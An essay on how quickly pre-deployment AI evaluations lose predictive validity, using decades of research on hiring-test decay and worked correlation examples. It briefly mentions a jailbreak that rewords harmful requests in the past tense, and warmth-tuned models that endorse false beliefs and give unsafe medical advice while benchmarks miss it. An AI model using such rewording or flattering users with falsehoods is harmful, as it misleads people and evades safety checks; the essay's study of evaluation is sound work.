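# How long pre-deployment AI evaluations stay valid: longer tasks, accumulating context and changing users

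## What an evaluation forecasts and how the forecast can go out of date

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI system's abilities or conduct that its developer, or an outside body, runs before release. The results matter mainly as a forecast of how the system will behave with millions of users over the following months. The developer decides whether to release the system, and with which safeguards, on the assumption that the results will carry over to real use. They may not carry over at all, or they may carry over for a while and then stop once users give the system longer tasks or the product around it changes.

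Researchers often complain that these forecasts are poor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, that pre-deployment evaluations often fail to predict real-world behaviour. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) makes the same complaint and adds that performance often shifts or collapses unpredictably as the demands of real use change. These statements don't establish whether a result that held in the week of release still holds six months later, or on a task ten times as long.

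Evaluations fall into two broad kinds: those that test what a system can do and those that test how it tends to behave. A coding test is of the first kind, called a capability evaluation. The evaluator collects programming tasks, notes how long a skilled programmer needs for each, and counts how many the system completes. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps with little human input) could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Newer systems can complete much longer tasks. Used as a forecast, the half-hour result means that a customer can expect the system to complete a similar task of that length.

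To test conduct, OpenAI uses a set of prompts called Challenging Prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains that these are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave, for instance by producing sexual content that the company forbids. If a new model fails on fewer of them than its predecessor did, we would expect the misbehaviour to become rarer after release. But because the prompts were chosen for having caused misbehaviour, the failure rate on them is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic. To estimate that rate, Williams and colleagues had to fit a line, on logarithmic scales, relating earlier models' test results to their measured rates in use, and then read the new model's rate off the line.

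### Predictor, criterion and correlation

Personnel psychologists, who study hiring tests, call the test result in such a forecast the predictor. The criterion is the later behaviour or performance that the result should forecast. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), a set of US federal rules on hiring tests, accept several kinds of evidence for a test, including data showing that its scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important parts of job performance. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, similarly requires that scores on benchmarks for AI agents predict performance in real deployment.

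The usual measure of how well a test predicts an outcome is the validity coefficient. This is the correlation between the predictor (the test result) and the criterion (the outcome) across the people, systems or behaviours tested, and it runs from −1 to 1. The table gives an example with five invented AI systems. Before release, developers count each system's failures per 1,000 difficult prompts. After release, they count instances of misbehaviour per 100,000 ordinary conversations in the first month and again in the sixth. The table shows two alternative outcomes for the sixth month.

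| System | Test: failures per 1,000 prompts | Month 1: rate per 100,000 | Month 6, if every rate triples | Month 6, if the order shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 6 | 18 | 10 |
| D | 40 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| E | 50 | 10 | 30 | 8 |
| Average | 30 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Correlation with test | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

In month 1, every ten extra failures on the test go with two more in use, so the points lie on a rising straight line and the correlation is 1. If A and B had swapped their numbers of failures in use, it would have been 0.9. A correlation near 0 would mean that the test scores don't help predict, at least with a straight line, which systems misbehave more in use. A negative correlation would mean that systems with worse test scores tend to do better in use.

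The 0.3 in the last column is the correlation, r, calculated from each system's distance from the average on both measures. The distances are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 on the test and 0, −4, 4, −2 and 2 in use. The products of each pair add up to 60. Dividing 60 by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(1,000 × 40) = 200, gives 0.3. The formula is r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

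Real coefficients for AI models are much less tidy. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses models' answers to a questionnaire about themselves as the predictor, and human ratings of their responses to prompts that called for actual behaviour as the main criterion. It finds a gap between the two. The study also estimates how consistent the human ratings are, because noise in the criterion lowers a correlation even when the test is sound. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, reports a median correlation of 0.01 for standard fixed-answer questionnaires. With only 14 models, though, the 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.61, which is compatible with both a useless test and a rather good one. Such small samples are normal in AI, where an evaluator may have a dozen models to compare, while a personnel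 psychologist may have thousands of employees.

Validity decay means that a fixed test result forecasts the criterion less well when the criterion comes from a later date or from longer use. A test whose coefficient is near zero on the first day has a different problem, because it has little accuracy to lose. Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which seven had flawed tasks. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. A test like that forecasts poorly from the start, and repeating it every month would not improve it.

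### Rank, level and decision

The table shows two different ways a forecast can go wrong. The last column shows a failure of rank, in which the average rate is still 6 but the order of the systems has changed. System C, which was in the middle on the test, is now the worst, and a customer who chose A over B for its better score made the wrong choice.

In the column where every rate triples, the systems stay in the same order and the correlation is still exactly 1, because multiplying all the values by the same positive number doesn't change a correlation. No validity coefficient can therefore detect this change in level. But anyone who used the month 1 figures as a forecast for month 6 would be wrong about every system by a factor of three. For a product with the average rate and ten million conversations a day, that means 1,800 bad responses a day instead of the forecast 600.

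(The coefficient is not purely a measure of order either. If E alone jumped from 10 to 100 while the others kept their month 1 rates, the order would be the same as before and the correlation would still drop to about 0.74.)

Suppose the developers based their release decisions on the forecast and promised to withdraw any system whose rate goes above 20 per 100,000. At the month 1 rates, all five stay. If the rates triple, D and E should be withdrawn, even though the correlation is still perfect. If the systems change order instead, the correlation collapses, but all five are still well under the limit, so every release decision remains correct. How much a fall in validity matters therefore depends on what people use the test for and how close the systems already were to the limit.

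Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction when they grade their forecasts of how often OpenAI's models would misbehave. They check whether each forecast correctly predicted if a given misbehaviour would become more or less common than under the previous model, and separately how close the predicted rate came to the real one. The first test concerns the ranking of the old and new models, and the second concerns the level. They treat the rate as the more ambitious target, since a forecaster who gets the rates right will generally get the direction right too, but can get the direction right without predicting the rates accurately.

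The *Uniform Guidelines* make a related distinction for hiring. Where ranking applicants would disadvantage a protected group more than a pass mark would, evidence good enough for the pass mark may not be good enough for the ranking. With AI systems, evidence can also be good enough for ranking but not for a pass mark. The tripled column, for example, ranks the systems perfectly but leads to the wrong conclusion about which ones pass.

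### Four things that change after the test

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. The text it takes in is its context, which consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages so far, the model's own earlier replies and any output from tools. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

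Engineers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop. The model writes a request, such as a command to run a program or open a web page. The scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or cost. When the context nears the limit of the model's window, the scaffold has to drop or summarise the older parts. Many scaffolds also save notes and add them to the context in a later session, which is roughly what people mean by an agent's memory. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system, which is the model plus the components that make it usable. The public uses only systems, so an evaluator who tests the model alone is forecasting the behaviour of something slightly different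 from what the public will use.

The task may get longer after the test. The length of a task or run is called its horizon, and people measure it in dependent steps (each relying on the ones before), in the working time a skilled human would need, or in clock time. These measures can easily differ for the same task. An agent might take 25 minutes and 300 steps to do a job that would take an accountant eight hours. A claim that a test result holds "up to eight hours" therefore means very little unless it specifies whether those are hours of human work or clock time.

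An assistant's context and memory may fill up even if each task stays short. When an assistant gets forty small requests in one conversation, its context already contains thirty-nine exchanges by the time it answers the last one. A test that puts every question in a fresh conversation never creates that situation. The natural units for measuring this buildup are turns or tokens, and perhaps sessions for saved memory.

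An evaluation can go out of date because of what happens after the test, even if the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed. Calendar time alone does not change such a model. If it is run in the same way, the same context gives the same spread of possible outputs in September as in March. But people can discover new ways to misuse it. Bengio and colleagues mention research showing that people could get past a model's safety training by rewording a harmful request in the past tense. That discovery raised the risk from the model, although the model itself had not changed.

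The users and the software around the model also change, but there is no obvious unit for measuring these changes. One can count events, such as a new tool, a rewritten set of instructions or a launch in another country, or measure how much this month's requests differ from those in the test. The effects can be large. Caban reports an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues on retail tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves a customer played by a second model. Swapping one simulated customer for another changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. On the software side, Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models tuned to sound warmer. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions,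 so rerunning the benchmarks would have revealed almost none of the increase in errors.

An estimate of how fast an evaluation loses validity needs a unit. The loss can be measured per doubling of task length, per ten thousand tokens of context, per month, or per change of tool or user group, and these rates may differ. If a developer tests an agent on one-hour tasks and customers give it twenty-hour tasks on the day of release, the evaluation is already out of date. The evaluation of a translation tool may still be valid after three years if one office keeps using the tool for the same short letters.

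Developers can also mistake the effect of longer runs for the effect of time passing. Suppose an agent's failures double between January and June while the typical run grows from one hour to six. A plot of failures by month would suggest that the evaluation had become outdated because of its age. But if the longer runs are the whole cause, repeating January's test at its original length in June will give the same result and miss the increase in failures.

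### Why hiring tests are a useful comparison

Employers have long faced a similar problem. An applicant takes a test in an afternoon, and the employer relies on the score for as long as the person stays, while the job, the firm and the person all change. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists have correlated the old test scores of people hired years earlier with their current performance, and have often found a weaker correlation than at the start. AI models are replaced too quickly to have a record that long.

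The profession also has long experience in deciding when the evidence for a test is too old. Its written standards include the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), now in its fifth edition. The *Uniform Guidelines* set no age limit for a validity study. There are "no absolutes", and employers should consider all the circumstances, including changes in the job and in the labour market. In AI, the job corresponds to what users ask of a system, and the labour market, from which applicants come, corresponds to the supply of models. A correlation measured on the models of 2024 may not hold for those of 2026.

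The *Uniform Guidelines* allow an employer to test applicants for a more senior job than the one on offer if most of the hires who stay will reach it within a reasonable period, which will "seldom be more than 5 years", and if there is no reason to doubt that the senior job will still need much the same skills. A developer who tests a model today for work it will get only after several upgrades to its tools is similarly assuming that the work will come reasonably soon and still need much the same skills.

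These rules are now in legal doubt for reasons unrelated to measurement. In an opinion of June 9, 2026, the Justice Department called them unlawful and unconstitutional, arguing that they encourage race-conscious decisions. The federal personnel agency, OPM (2026), has since removed references to them from its regulations. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines.

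The comparison with hiring is limited because the table reports correlations. An employer with fifty applicants and five posts mostly needs to rank the applicants correctly, and a correlation is a reasonable measure of that. A developer often has a single candidate model and a release date, and needs to know whether that model will misbehave twice or six times in 100,000 conversations. A correlation can't provide that rate, however many years of hiring data it is based on.

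## How much hiring tests lose predictive power over time

In *Adding a Dimension*, a technical paper for the US Air Force, Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990) tried to measure how much validity human ability tests lose when they predict performance further into the future. They collected studies in which researchers tested people once and then measured their performance on at least three later occasions. Each study gives a sequence of validity coefficients, which are the correlations between test scores and performance on each successive occasion.

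They left out studies that compared newcomers with veterans, because researchers must follow the same people to see whether their rankings change over time. They also left out studies that reported only two correlations or only a graph. That left 41 articles with 77 sequences. In 54 of these, the predictor was a test or another earlier measure, such as undergraduate grades. In the other 23, it was an early score on the same measure, such as the first trial of a task used to predict later trials. A correlation between performance in one period and performance in another is called a stability coefficient.

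For each sequence, Hulin and colleagues fitted a straight line to the correlations in time order and took the difference between the line's two ends. Suppose a test correlates 0.45, 0.41, 0.30 and 0.32 with performance at four successive reviews. The fitted line falls by 0.05 per review, so the drop from first to last is 0.15. With this method, one noisy correlation at either end can't determine the result alone.

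Validity fell in 44 of the 54 predictive sequences, and stability fell in all 23 of the others. The average drop in the predictive sequences, before any corrections, was 0.15. If rises and falls were equally likely, 44 or more falls out of 54 would happen less than once in 100,000 tries. (The real evidence is somewhat weaker than that, since several sequences can come from the same group of people.)

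Hulin and colleagues thought the declines raised "serious questions about the benefits of using selection tests", which seems too strong for a drop of 0.15. If job performance is linearly related to test scores, the expected gain from hiring high scorers is proportional to the validity coefficient. A test whose validity falls from 0.50 to 0.35 therefore keeps 70% of its benefit.

They also report that the correlation between validity and order in time within each predictive sequence averaged −0.80. This measures how regular the decline is, not its size, so a sequence of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 would give a correlation of −1.

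Some predictors held steady or improved over time. In more than 20 law schools, scores on the law school admission test predicted grades less well with each year of study, while undergraduate grades predicted them about equally well throughout. Both were compared with the same law school grades, so a fault in those grades can't easily explain why only the test scores became less predictive. In a laboratory study, a measure of people's sense of their own movements predicted their coordination better as they practised, as the researchers had expected. A study of scientists' papers and patents found three more cases in which prediction improved over time.

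### What the statistical corrections did

A hiring test's validity coefficient, its correlation with measured performance, can fall over the years even if the test still predicts real performance just as well. One possible reason is that the performance measure, such as supervisors' ratings, has become noisier. A measure's reliability is the correlation between two measurements when nothing real has changed between them. The observed correlation equals the test's correlation with true performance multiplied by the square root of that reliability, so noise lowers it, an effect psychologists call attenuation. If a test correlates 0.50 with true performance and the ratings have a reliability of 0.64, the observed correlation is 0.50 × √0.64 = 0.40.

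Another possible reason is range restriction. A test's correlation with performance shrinks when workers' performance varies less, which may happen once the slowest have quit. If r is the original correlation and u is the new standard deviation of performance divided by the old one, the standard formula for the restricted correlation is ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²). With u = 0.6, a correlation of 0.50 would fall to 0.33.

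Hulin and colleagues tried to remove both effects, but most of the original studies hadn't published enough information. They could correct 15 of the 54 predictive sequences for changes in the spread of performance, and the correction made the decline steeper in seven. We'd expect roughly that result if the spread widened about as often as it narrowed, so range restriction is a poor explanation for the declines in those 15 sequences.

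The correction for noise had a much more consistent effect, making the decline steeper in 25 of 31 sequences. Both corrections could be applied to only 14 sequences. Together, they made the decline steeper in 12 of those and raised the average drop from 0.15 to 0.60.

The 0.60 is not a usable estimate. It includes one drop of 1.21, which would take even a perfect correlation down to −0.21. Hulin and colleagues preferred the median, 0.29, and the mean after removing the largest and smallest drops, 0.45. But the two means are inconsistent. If twelve drops average 0.45 and the two removed were 1.21 and 0.10, the mean of all fourteen is 0.48, not 0.60.

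Selection also explains part of the difference between the corrected and uncorrected averages. The uncorrected average of 0.15 includes the ten sequences that rose or stayed level. The corrected average leaves them out because none had enough information for either correction.

A more basic problem is that correcting for noise makes almost any decline look steeper, because it divides each correlation by a number below 1. If observed validity falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and reliability is 0.64 throughout, the correction divides both values by 0.8, giving 0.50 and 0.375. The drop grows from 0.10 to 0.125. That 25 of the 31 declines became steeper after correction is therefore weak evidence that noise had been hiding how much validity fell.

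The reliabilities are also doubtful. The original studies did not report them about 90% of the time, and in those cases Hulin and colleagues used the correlation between neighbouring trials instead. This works if people's true ranking stays the same between trials. But beginners' ranking often changes, and this method counts that real change as noise.

Suppose a computer records trainee typists' speed without error, and a test correlates 0.40 with that speed at every stage, so its validity never falls. In the first week the trainees' speed ranking changes often, and neighbouring trials correlate 0.64. By the last week the ranking has settled, and neighbouring trials correlate 0.81. The substitute correction divides validity by the square root of these correlations, so the corrected validity falls from 0.40 / √0.64 = 0.50 to 0.40 / √0.81 = 0.44 even though the true validity is constant. If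 validity had really fallen from 0.40 to 0.30, the same correction would have given a fall from 0.50 to 0.33.

Beginners' scores may also be noisier than experts' scores, and if so, the early validities should be raised by more. A correlation between neighbouring trials can't distinguish noise from real change, so we don't know how much of the extra decline comes from each. The uncorrected 0.15 is the safer figure, although it could be too high or too low.

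SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* describes a 2022 paper in which Sackett and colleagues criticised a related correction, arguing that earlier meta-analyses had systematically overcorrected for range restriction. Those corrections had a different purpose, estimating a test's overall validity, but the published figures again depended heavily on researchers' assumptions about missing data.

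### How correlations shrink with distance in time

The 23 stability sequences fell even more regularly than the predictive ones, with an average correlation of −0.94 between stability and order in time. January's performance resembles February's more than March's, and March's more than June's. Psychologists call this pattern a simplex. Peterson, Hanson and Wolfe (1996), in *The Estimation of Incremental Validity in an Employment Setting*, a literature review for the US Navy, give the rule behind it. For any three times i, j and k, in that order,

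ρ(i,k) = ρ(i,j) × ρ(j,k),

where ρ is the correlation between scores at the two times. The rule holds when the changes people undergo between one time and the next are unrelated to where they stood before.

If performance in each month correlates 0.90 with performance in the month before, then performance two months apart correlates 0.90² = 0.81, and performance five months apart correlates 0.59. If a hiring test has a validity of 0.50 in the first month, and predicts later performance only by predicting first-month performance, then its validity after n further months is 0.50 × 0.90ⁿ. After five further months, it is about 0.30.

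The result is very sensitive to month-to-month stability. If stability were 0.98, validity after five further months would be 0.45, but if it were 0.80, validity would fall to 0.16.

Real scores never follow the rule exactly, because noise lowers every observed correlation. Peterson and colleagues describe a study in which Honzik, MacFarlane and Allen (1948) gave 252 children intelligence tests repeatedly over 18 years. After about age eight, tests one year apart correlated 0.90 on average. A pure simplex would give 0.81 for tests two years apart, but the actual figure was 0.88.

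These correlations are consistent with noise lowering every correlation by the same factor while real change accumulates. If R is the test's reliability and s is the yearly stability of the children's true scores, then R × s = 0.90 and R × s² = 0.88, which gives s ≈ 0.98 and R ≈ 0.92. This agrees with an independent estimate that Peterson and colleagues quote from Cronbach, who put the reliability of such tests on immediate retesting in the low 0.90s. Most of the gap between 0.90 and a perfect correlation therefore comes from noise that would be present even if the children retook the test the same day.

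Mistaking 0.90 for the yearly rate of real change gives a predicted correlation of 0.59 after five years, while separating out the noise gives 0.82. The same error is possible with any test that gives slightly different results each time. Detecting it means separating R from s, which requires at least two follow-ups at different intervals or a repeat test on the same day.

*The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* (2005), a meta-analysis of employees' performance over time, finds that correlations between performance measures fall as the interval grows but level off above zero, so some differences between workers apparently last. A simplex with constant stability doesn't seem to fit this pattern, because it implies that the correlations eventually shrink to nothing.

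The table compares two invented cases. In both, validity starts at 0.50 and the correlation between first-period and second-period performance is 0.90. In one case, the correlation with first-period performance keeps falling by a tenth each period. In the other, it levels off at 0.50, following the formula 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of periods after the first. The table assumes that validity shrinks in proportion to this correlation.

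| Further periods | Validity if correlations fall towards zero | Validity if they level off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Researchers could hardly tell the two cases apart from only five periods of data unless the study was enormous. By period 20, the test is nearly useless in one case and keeps half its validity in the other.

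### Whether validity declines in real jobs

Psychologists had been arguing about such declines well before 1990, under the name of dynamic criteria. Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander (1985) pointed out that the term covered three different claims: that a group's average performance changes over time, that the validity of a test changes, and that people's rank order on performance changes. If every new worker's output doubles, for example, only the average changes. Peterson and colleagues report that Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander judged the evidence for changing validity and changing rank order weak, and attributed what evidence there was to range restriction and to what they called temporal unreliability.

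Austin, Humphreys and Hulin (1989) objected that this verdict rested on statistical tests with little power to detect a decline. Their objection is sound. If a hiring test's validity falls from 0.40 to 0.30 among 100 workers whose early and late performance correlate 0.60, a standard significance test of the difference gives a statistic of about 1.2, well below the 1.96 that researchers usually require. A reviewer who checks such studies one pair of correlations at a time will keep concluding that validity did not fall, even if it fell in nearly every study. Austin and colleagues wanted reviewers to look at the whole pattern of correlations instead.

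They also complained that "temporal unreliability" renames the changes without explaining them. If workers' ranks differ between January and June, the difference could be noise or real change. Measuring the same workers twice within a short time can help tell which. If those two measurements agree closely and the January and June ranks still differ, noise is not the explanation.

*The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* separates measurement noise from real change in performance. Reliability ranges from 0.83 for subjective measures, such as supervisors' ratings, in simple jobs down to 0.50 for objective measures in complex ones. Stability over one year ranges from 0.85 to 0.67. Barrett and his co-authors were right that there is a lot of noise, but performance also really changes. A measure with a reliability of 0.50 and a one-year stability of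 0.67 would show a raw correlation of about 0.34 from one year to the next.

The psychologist Phillip Ackerman raised a different objection to Henry and Hulin's paper in 1989. He accepted that performance scores form a simplex but denied that the validity of ability tests must therefore fall. The calculation that turned 0.50 into 0.30 depended on the assumption that the test is linked to later performance only through early performance. Without that assumption, a test can predict performance in the sixth month better than in the first. Ackerman also cited studies in which tests of some abilities became more valid over time.

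Henry and Hulin had treated early performance on a task as much the same as a test taken before it. Hulin and colleagues defended a version of this view a year later, arguing that a first trial differs little from a job sample, a piece of the work that applicants do as a test. But they analysed the two kinds of sequence separately, so a reader who sides with Ackerman can ignore the 23 stability sequences and is still left with 44 declines out of 54.

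Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, also questioned the 54 studies, objecting that few were field studies that paired a real predictor with a real criterion. They also argued that Hulin's inclusion rules were so restrictive that they excluded a large body of relevant personnel-selection data. For example, if an employer had checked a hiring test against performance after one year and again after five, the rules would have excluded the results because they included only two correlations.

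Hulin and colleagues had said that both laboratory and field studies were well represented. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a field study. Studies of student pilots and law students take place outside the laboratory, but these students are not employees doing a job they were hired for. Other sequences came from tasks such as the pursuit rotor, in which a person tries to keep a pointer on a moving target, often for no more than an hour or two. Such studies are weak evidence of how well a hiring test will predict performance in an employee's fifth year.

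Later researchers followed employees in real jobs to look more closely at how individuals change. In *Dynamic Criteria and the Measurement of Change*, Hofmann, Jacobs and Baratta found that the performance of individual insurance salespeople followed systematic trends, which differed from person to person. *Using Hierarchical Linear Modeling to Examine Dynamic Performance Criteria Over Time* (1997) examined 408 sewing-machine operators over 24 weeks and treated initial performance and rate of improvement as separate outcomes that ability might explain. A test that mostly predicts who will improve fastest can become more strongly correlated with performance as differences in improvement accumulate, while one that mostly predicts who starts well can lose validity over the same weeks.

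The evidence for a decline is more consistent in universities. Peterson and colleagues describe a series of studies that averaged each undergraduate year's grades separately and found that admission tests predicted them less well each year. Butler and McCauley (1987) found no such decline at the US Air Force Academy. Lloyd Humphreys, who had run several of the earlier studies, found this puzzling and suspected that the Academy's figures were cumulative averages. A cumulative average in the final year still includes first-year grades, so it would hide much of any decline.

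Peterson and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear consensus" about what happens to the validity of ability tests over time. In a later review, *The Past, Present, and Future of Dynamic Performance Research*, Sturman (2007) considers it established that job performance changes but leaves open how predictable the changes are. The evidence that validity declines is good for students, trainees and people practising a new task. It is much weaker for employees in ordinary jobs, and the direction of change seems to depend on which ability the test measures.

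### Why there is no standard rate of decay

Even if the average drop of 0.15 is accurate, we can't convert it into a loss per month or per year. The predictive studies in the collection lasted from 8 minutes to nearly 22 years, and Hulin and colleagues mostly numbered the measurements in order (first, second, third), regardless of the time between them. A drop of 0.15 over a short laboratory session therefore counts the same in the average as a drop of 0.15 over two decades of a career.

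They knew about the problem and also tried the logarithm of elapsed time, which compresses long intervals, but worried that it still gave very long studies too much weight. Sequences with more measurements also tended to show larger drops. An average over a different mix of studies could easily have been 0.10 or 0.25.

Hulin and colleagues thought the declines came from whatever happened to people as they learned and worked, not from time itself. They used time as a stand-in because they had no better measure. In an 8-minute study, what happens to people can only be practice, tiredness or the like, while over 22 years it can include promotions, new machinery and illness.

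AI evaluators could copy the design of the hiring studies, though the studies supply no figure, such as "0.15 a year", that would carry over to AI systems. An evaluator could keep the original test scores for a dozen agents, measure the same agents' performance on tasks of one, four and sixteen hours, and see how the correlation between test scores and performance changes as the tasks get longer. Repeating some of the runs at each length would show how much of the change is noise. With only a dozen agents, the correlations would be very imprecise, and it would take many such studies to establish even the direction of the trend.

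## Why validity declines and which causes AI systems share

A hiring test may predict someone's fifth year at work less well than their first for several reasons. The person's abilities may have changed since the test, or the work may have come to depend on abilities that the test didn't measure. Colleagues may also have adjusted to one another, so that the differences between them shrank. Any of these would produce the falling correlations that Hulin and colleagues found in 44 of 54 sequences, so we can't tell from the declines alone which explanation is right.

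An employer needs to know why a test's validity has declined, because the remedies differ. If people have changed, giving them the same test again will update the forecast. If the work has changed, new scores on the old test won't help much, and the employer needs a different test. If colleagues have only become more alike, the test may have been worth using all along. An AI developer whose forecasts have gone wrong faces much the same choice between rerunning an old evaluation and writing a new one.

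### Changing people

In the early 1970s, Alvares and Hulin argued that validity declines because people change. They treated ability as the relevant skills and knowledge a person has at the moment, rather than as a fixed capacity. Learning a complex task increases ability, and it does so more for some people than for others. A trainee pilot who scored below a classmate before flight school may overtake her during fifteen weeks of flying. The task still requires the same abilities, but the old scores no longer accurately reflect which trainees have them.

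If this is right, a test taken after training should predict the last trial about as well as a test taken before training predicted the first. Dunham checked this in 1974 with a task in which people track a moving target. According to Hulin and colleagues, scores from after training predicted the final trial better than scores from before training did, but less well than those earlier scores had predicted the first trial. Alvares and Hulin had found similar results a year earlier.

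Suppose, with invented numbers, that the early test correlates 0.50 with the first trial and 0.30 with the last. If the late test correlates 0.40 with the last trial, retesting recovers 0.10 of the 0.20 that was lost, and something else must explain the other 0.10.

Dunham concluded that changing abilities explained part of the decline and that there was no evidence for changing task requirements. The second half of that conclusion seems too strong. If even fresh scores predict the final trial less well than old scores predicted the first, the final trial may simply depend less on the abilities in the test, which is what the rival explanation claims. Noisier scores on the final trial would have the same effect. (The account of Dunham's work also comes from Hulin, whose own theory came off better in it.)

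Later data weaken the explanation that large declines in validity happen because people's abilities change, at least if ability means what intelligence tests measure. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 205 studies that tested the same people more than once, 87,408 people in all. For 20-year-olds tested five years apart, the average correlation between the two scores was 0.76. Correlations were lower over longer gaps but levelled off after about five years. The paper also cites the Scottish Mental Surveys, in which intelligence scores at age 11 correlated 0.67 with scores 59 years later.

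Some of the gap between 0.76 and 1 comes from noise in the tests. If their reliability is 0.90, people's true abilities correlate about 0.84 over the five years (0.76 / 0.90). If changing abilities were the only cause of decline, a hiring test with a validity of 0.50 would then drop by 0.08 in five years, to 0.42 (0.50 × 0.84). In the collection by Hulin and colleagues, the average drop was 0.15 before statistical corrections and the median was 0.29 after them, although their shortest study lasted only 8 minutes.

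Alvares and Hulin could reply that this misses their point, since a person's skill at tracking a target can improve a lot in an hour while their general intelligence stays the same. But then much of the dispute is about whether to call that improvement a change in ability, as they do, or learning the job. Hulin and colleagues more or less concede this when they write that definitions and implicit assumptions about ability determine many of the conclusions in the field.

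### Changing work

The psychologist Edwin Fleishman held that practice changes which abilities a task requires, even if the task looks the same. Several critics, including Alvares and Hulin, found flaws in his evidence. Phillip Ackerman later made the idea more specific by describing three phases of skill learning. At first, the learner has to work out what to do, and general reasoning ability matters most. Once she has a procedure and is getting faster at it, perceptual speed matters more, meaning how quickly she can recognise and compare simple things. When the procedure is nearly automatic, the remaining differences between people are mostly in physical speed and coordination.

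This sequence depends on the task being consistent, so that the same signal always calls for the same response. Sorting parcels by postcode can become automatic, but handling unusual insurance claims continues to require reasoning because the next claim may be unlike all the earlier ones. Ackerman's theory therefore predicts that a reasoning test loses validity for parcel sorters but not for claims handlers.

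Farrell and McDaniel tested this in 2001 with data from the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery. The best predictor shifted as workers gained experience in consistent jobs, but general ability remained the best predictor in inconsistent jobs.

Lievens, Ones and Dilchert found in 2009 that personality scores predicted medical students' grades better in the later years of their studies, when practical work makes up more of the training. This rise in validity is especially hard to explain if only people change, because an outdated score should not become a better predictor. The law school results in the previous section also suggest that something besides the students changed. Admission test scores lost validity over the course while undergraduate grades kept theirs, although both described the students as they had been before they arrived. Hulin and colleagues saw no obvious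 explanation for this, but a change in what the course demands in its later years would be one explanation.

Kevin Murphy proposed a different timetable in *Is the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Job Performance Stable Over Time?* (1989). In his model, ability matters most in transition stages, when workers are learning new tasks or doing unfamiliar ones, and less in maintenance stages, when they know the work well. If a firm replaces its accounting software in a clerk's sixth year, she has to learn new tasks again, and her old test score should become more useful for predicting her performance. A plot of validity against years since hiring would not show this, because clerks at different firms get new software at different points in their employment. Murphy argued that his model explains findings that a model with a constant effect of ability can't, which is weaker support than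 a new experiment would be.

*Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks* (Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues, 2018) provides the best direct comparison of the two explanations. Most studies test people only once, so later performance is always further from the test, and both explanations predict the same decline in validity. The invented correlations below show how a second test date separates them. On the left, people's abilities drift, and each extra year between test and grades multiplies the correlation by 0.9. On the right, abilities stay the same, but fourth-year college grades depend on them less.

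| When students took the test | People change: first-year grades | People change: fourth-year grades | Work changes: first-year grades | Work changes: fourth-year grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before college | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Three years earlier | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

A study with only the top row can't show whether the people or the work changed. Adding the bottom row separates the two, because there the age of the score matters a lot if people change and not at all if the work changes.

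Dahlke and colleagues had up to four consecutive years of students' high school test scores and all four years of their college grades. When they compared older and newer scores against grades from the same point in college, the age of the scores made only a modest difference to validity. Changes in what determined performance had much stronger effects.

All the test scores came from before college, so the comparison shows only how much students' abilities shifted during high school. If college then changed some students' abilities more than others', the result would look like a change in the work. Testing the students again in their fourth year, as Dunham did with his trackers, would have helped to distinguish a change in ability from a change in the work. However, Breit and colleagues find that abilities become steadily more stable through childhood and stay stable from late adolescence,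 so if the scores lost little accuracy over three years of high school, they should lose even less over three years of college.

Averaging grades over several years can also hide a decline in validity. *SAT Score Relationships with College GPA* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2024) uses the cumulative average from the first year to the fourth. Humphreys suspected that this kind of average hid a decline at the Air Force Academy. Suppose a test's correlation with each separate year's grades falls from 0.50 to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, and any two years' grades correlate 0.50 with each other. The test's correlation with the four-year average is then 0.35 / √0.625, or about 0.44, which is only about 0.06 below its correlation with first-year grades. A developer who reports a model's average failure rate since release will hide a recent change in the same way.

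### Colleagues who adjust to one another

Lloyd Humphreys suggested to Hulin and colleagues that people may also adjust their effort to the group they work in. Those who see they are well below its average try harder, and those well above it may ease off. Performance then moves towards the average, and the test loses its ability to predict who will do better.
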